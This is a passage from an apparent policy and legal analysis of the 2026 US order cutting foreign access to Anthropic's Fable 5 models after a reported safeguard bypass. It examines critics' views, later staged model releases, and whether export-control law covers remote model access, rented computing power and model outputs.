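Here p is the probability that the bypass is serious, H is the harm it could cause before anyone fixed it, f is the share of that harm a shutdown would prevent, and C is the cost of the shutdown. Suppose H is $10 billion and C is $100 million. If attackers have no substitute for the model, f is 1 and the shutdown is worthwhile if p exceeds 1%. If they could do 90% of the harm with other models, f falls to 0.1 and p has to exceed 10%. If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, f is close to zero for that kind of attack, and the argument for a shutdown fails even if H is very large.

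Many critics think the government underestimated C. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the order risked wasting the limited time American organisations have to repair their software before China has an equivalent model. The Council would give good tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get them too. CEPA sees greater harm in allied governments having now watched Washington cut off access on its own, with immediate effect and no real means of appeal. Brookings, another Washington think tank, says the administration should work with trusted G7 partners on safety reviews instead of surprising them.

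The damage may extend to companies that had no part in the dispute. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said that everyone who uses AI will now expect future models from OpenAI and Google to be seen as serious security risks too. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, developers' flagship products "can be suspended with little warning".

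Critics also found the order hard to reconcile with the administration's other policies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the move "baffling" because the administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China while denying the models to close allies. A week before the order, Trump had directed that no company or adversary should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security points out that the government then made Anthropic do the same to allied governments.

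Critics disagree about whether the models were dangerous in the wrong hands and whether carelessness explains why the order worked badly. A second CEPA article says that officials overstated the added risk and that the ban did nothing about the real problem, the exploitable flaws in so much commercial software. It agrees, though, that doubts about American reliability are justified. Most of these judgements date from June and July, so their claims about trust are forecasts. On the evidence available, the government had good reason to investigate quickly, but a weak case for keeping both models unavailable for weeks once it could check what other models did.

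### Releases after June

Before the order ended, it also affected OpenAI. On 26 June, the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced that its three GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the administration had approved the partners. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, later reached ordinary users.

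Government review was still officially voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to submit models for testing 30 days before general release, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying. The American and British governments had tested Fable 5 before its release, but that did not protect it. Companies now know that the government may act against them if they decline a voluntary request. Chicago Policy Review cites GPT-5.6 as an example of how the US government can influence a release without a formal ban.

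Anthropic wants clearer rules about when a bypass is serious enough to justify action. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale that scores a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass Amazon reported would score very low on the first criterion. Such a scale would give officials a better basis for decisions than a company's word, provided someone other than the developer does the scoring.

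Companies have since staged several releases, including those of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Both companies have their own reasons for caution with models that can attack software, so a staged release doesn't by itself show that the government asked for one. This makes informal influence hard to measure from outside, and it is also harder to challenge than a formal order. The law firm Mayer Brown reports in an article on Mondaq that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the June letter. A customer kept waiting for GPT-5.6 had no order to challenge in court.

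## Whether the law treats a model's reply as an export

American export law has never clearly settled whether anything is exported when a foreigner uses a model that stays on a computer in the United States. Anyone who challenges the June letter in court has to address that question. It also matters beyond that dispute, because the Commerce Department can require licences for exports but has no general power to decide who may buy an online service.

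### How export controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most goods, software and technology, including items with both civilian and military uses. The State Department has separate, stricter rules for weapons and related technical data.

Under the Commerce rules, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the end use. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items and gives each a classification number. A chip that can go freely to one country may need a licence for another. BIS also bars sales to some companies by name. Even an unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows, for example, that it will help to build a chemical weapon. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, so exporters can't protect themselves by not asking about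 the end use.

BIS can also tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for specified items. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule.

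A company can also make an export inside the United States. If it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An American company that shows controlled chip designs to a French engineer in California therefore needs whatever licence it would need to send them to France. SEMI (2026), a trade association for chipmakers, lists telephone calls, emails, factory tours and computer access among the ways a deemed export can occur. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

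These rules suit things that one party hands to another. With a hosted model, there are four candidates for the thing exported.

| Possible export | What the customer receives | Treatment in American law, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of the model | An export if they leave the country, but no longer on the list of sensitive items |
| Computing service | Time on somebody else's chips | Traditionally not an export, though a new rule restricts large-scale use of chips abroad by Chinese companies |
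| Access to a model | The ability to send it requests | Traditionally not an export, but Commerce required a licence for it in June |
| A single reply | Text, code or a design | An export if it contains controlled technology and goes to a foreigner |

### Weights

Weights are the simplest case, because someone can send a copy of them abroad. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of certain advanced closed models to its export control list. It did so through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The new classification, 4E091, covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in China's draft controls. It excluded weights that a developer had already published.

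Ordinary API customers never receive the weights, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, so the control would have had little effect on them. But a developer that copied its weights to a data centre abroad, perhaps to serve customers there faster, would have been exporting them.

The control would also have affected the developer's own staff, because giving the weights to a foreign researcher is a deemed export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warns that such a control could shut out some of the people needed to fix a safety problem and make it much harder to hire foreign talent.

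BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It formally removed most of the rule, including the classification for model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). There is no longer a control written specifically for weights, but controls on recipients and end uses can still apply to unlisted items. For example, a developer would need a licence to send its weights to Chinese military intelligence.

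### Rented computing power

In January 2009, BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014.

The opinion became much more important once the United States restricted chip sales to China. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in another country. National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed International, which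 has an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. These are companies based in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of these places.

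The rule also applies after delivery, so a data centre that starts serving such companies on this scale needs a licence even if the original shipment was legal. One that was already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt.

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS uses to compare chips:

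TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, scores 15,832, so a centre crosses the threshold of 12,000,000 when it makes 758 H100s available to these companies. National Law Review calculates that 223 of the newer B300 chips are enough.

A cluster of 757 H100s is small for training a frontier model. Running at 40% of peak speed, it would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and about two years to perform a fifth as many, the amount used for the largest Chinese models released so far. Running a finished model takes much less computing power, and a company could spread that work over several smaller data centres. BIS tried to prevent this by counting data centres together if a network lets them share work "as a unified whole". But data centres that only run a model don't need to be closely linked,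 so a company may still be able to avoid the rule by splitting the work.

### Checking the customer's customers

A chip seller now has to find out who rents the chips from its data-centre customer. To show that it did not know of a restricted use, it must obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether those checks cover direct and indirect ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

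This rule is stricter than most AI providers' terms of service, because a lack of information counts against the seller. But the seller must trace ownership from one step further away than Anthropic does when it looks for Chinese-controlled customers. A data centre's tenant may also resell the capacity it rents, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule covers access through an intermediary.

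BIS added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The licence requirements apply whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips, so they don't depend on working out who will use them.

### Whether renting was already illegal

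BIS also claims that some of this business has been illegal since November 2023, when companies began to need a licence to send advanced chips to many third countries "for an entity" based in China. BIS now interprets that phrase to include chips in a data centre where a Chinese company is the only remote user or uses more than half of the computing power. It says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

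BIS can base an argument on the word "for". If a company builds a data centre in Malaysia to serve a single Chinese tenant, it is natural to say the chips are for that tenant, even though someone else owns them.

But Morrison Foerster calls the claims by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about past data centres "contestable", and several arguments count against them. BIS illustrated the earlier wording with a Chinese cloud provider located abroad, which would hold the chips itself, rather than a Chinese customer renting from someone else. That wording did not include the 50% test. BIS had also twice told the industry that supplying computing capacity was not an export.

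The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, did not settle the matter. It confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied to Chinese-owned companies outside China, but did not mention remote tenants. It also stated that genuine data-centre operators need not stop using chips they already had. An operator that relied on this would have a reasonable defence, though a weaker one if its only tenant was Chinese.

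A separate doubt about the new rule is whether BIS can require a licence when a foreign company already has the chip and is only taking on a new customer. Attaching conditions to the sale of a chip, by contrast, is ordinary export control. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer", which the law allows it to control. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

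### Whether the November rule covers hosted models

The rule mainly concerns rented computing power, but it may also apply to some hosted models. It controls chips, servers and related software and technology, and the need for a licence depends on who gets computing power from them. It does not make access to a model, or a model's reply, a controlled item. In the same document, BIS removed the control on model weights, which suggests it did not mean the rule to regulate models directly.

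However, the rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" the restricted companies, and BIS says it wants to prevent both the training and running of advanced models. A company that runs a model for a Chinese customer is using its chips for that customer. Law firms describe the rule's scope differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) concludes that a licence is necessary when remote access is used to train or supply models for restricted companies. WilmerHale also thinks the rule can apply when a data centre's permitted customer provides models to a company in a restricted country. National Law Review's summary describes access to computing power, directly or through an intermediary, without mentioning the supply of models.

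Jones Day and WilmerHale's reading fits the words "indirect" and "for", but it is hard to apply. Suppose a data centre in Singapore runs a model on 10,000 H100s for customers worldwide. If Chinese companies account for 5% of the work, they use the equivalent of 500 chips, which is below the threshold. At 10% they use the equivalent of 1,000, which is above it. But their share may change every hour, and their requests may run on the same chips as everyone else's. BIS could explain in its final rule how to count shared use, and it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

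Even on the broad reading, the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. National Law Review points out that a Chinese company could therefore rent computing power in an American data centre without triggering it. An American model running on American servers could also answer requests from China without triggering the rule. Anthropic already refuses such customers under its own policy, so the rule would matter more to a foreign company that hosts open-weight models for Chinese users, or to a Chinese developer that rents chips abroad to serve its own model.

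### Access and the June letter

Before June, BIS treated hosted software much as it treated computing power. Letting foreigners remotely use software on an American server did not count as an export, provided that they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. This summary comes from an alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (Legal 500, 2026). An API fits this description well, except that a model can write new technical material in its replies.

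The deemed-export rule does not fill this gap, because it covers the release of technology or source code, and a Canadian in Boston who uses Fable 5 to plan a holiday receives neither.

Commerce gave two legal grounds for requiring a licence in June. The first was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which directs the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and directs Commerce to control their export. It also allows interim controls, including a letter telling a company that it needs a licence, which help Commerce respond quickly to a new model with unusual abilities.

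The difficulty is the process the section requires. Several agencies must help identify a technology, the public must have a chance to comment, and the government must consider the technology's development abroad and whether controls would be effective. Two products from one company are an odd thing to identify as a technology, particularly if, as Anthropic says, a freely downloadable Chinese model could write the same exploit. Commerce could reply that an interim control would be pointless if it had to wait for the full process.

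The second ground was section 744.22 of the regulations, which requires a licence for exports to military-intelligence users, or for their purposes, in China, Russia and certain other countries. It also applies to unlisted items, and BIS can inform a company that there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to such users. The government had some reason to worry, because a Chinese state group had used Claude for intrusions in 2025 and Anthropic could not reliably tell who its users were.

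Section 744.22 is about particular users in particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including those Anthropic employs. Just Security calls this breadth unprecedented. Rozenshtein, writing before the grounds were public, thought Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop dangerous replies. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could stop them.

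Both grounds also leave the original question unresolved, because they provide for controls on exports and transfers without making the remote use of a model an export. Commerce would have had a stronger legal basis in section 744.6, which restricts Americans from supporting foreign military intelligence and covers services even if nothing leaves the country. That section would justify refusing access to suspected intelligence officers, but it would hardly justify banning a Canadian hospital.

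The legal case for the letter is therefore fairly good for suspected military-intelligence users and weak for everybody else. A court may never decide the point. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual form of judicial review, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce also lifted the controls after 18 days, so a judge might conclude there is nothing left to rule on. If no court rules, another company that gets a similar letter will have to either obey at once or risk penalties over an untested argument.

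### When a reply contains controlled technology

The Law Reform Institute, which tested models with questions about military equipment, argues that a model's output can be controlled technology regardless of who or what generated it. Export law classifies information by its content. If an American engineer needs a licence to email a missile component's design to a customer abroad, it would be strange if having a model write the email removed that requirement.

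This is the strongest argument for treating some API use as an export, because the customer does receive something. It needs no new theory of remote access. Rozenshtein makes a related point about the Commerce rules, which arguably cover some replies because they define technology as information necessary for the development or use of certain items. Those rules already control some technology for developing software that breaks into computers, with exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

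The main limit is that neither department controls published information, meaning information freely available to the public, for example in a library book or on an open website. A model that repeats a published paper is therefore not exporting controlled technology, even if the paper is about missiles.

The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines published facts into a design that nobody has published. A provider's stronger argument might be that the design adds nothing to what an ordinary engineer could find in the published sources, though somebody would have to compare the reply with those sources to know. The argument that the answer is public because anyone can ask the question seems weak, since an answer written for one customer has not been made available to anyone else, and another customer might get a different one.

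A provider can't determine whether a reply needs an export licence while a customer waits. The same reply may be legal to give an American but need a licence for a Briton, and the provider often doesn't know the customer's nationality. Specialists also disagree about borderline items, and a formal government ruling takes weeks.

Some invented figures show why human review can't solve this. Suppose a provider sends 100 million replies a day, and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 as controlled technology, producing about 100,000 false alarms a day. If a specialist needs 15 minutes to review each one, the provider would need about 3,100 specialists working eight-hour days. Reviewing suspicious accounts takes far fewer people because there are far fewer accounts than replies.

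A provider that wanted to comply would probably block whole topics, such as missile guidance, for anyone whose nationality it had not checked, and this would also block a good deal of published material. Holding providers responsible for every reply would lead to this kind of overblocking. If they were responsible only for replies they knew to be controlled, they would have a reason to avoid finding out which replies were controlled. A duty to run reasonable filters and checks would avoid both problems, but neither set of rules provides a clear standard of that kind for hosted models.

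### The bill in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the argument by extending export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by an overwhelming majority, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). It had not become law by 18 November. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

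Opponents of the November rule and of the June letter can cite the bill's history as evidence that Commerce did not already have the power to control remote access. WilmerHale reports that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because officials believed they needed a change in the law to get that power. Rozenshtein draws a similar inference from the House's passage of the bill.

The Act would give the restrictions on rented chips a much firmer legal basis, since advanced chips are already on the list of controlled items. It would do less for controls on models. Commerce removed the classification for model weights in November, so if the Act covers only the remote use of controlled technology, Commerce would first have to put a model or its weights back on the list. Congress would also have to decide when the government may cut off a model and how a company or customer can appeal. Rozenshtein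 thinks this requires a separate framework with clear standards and a defined process.
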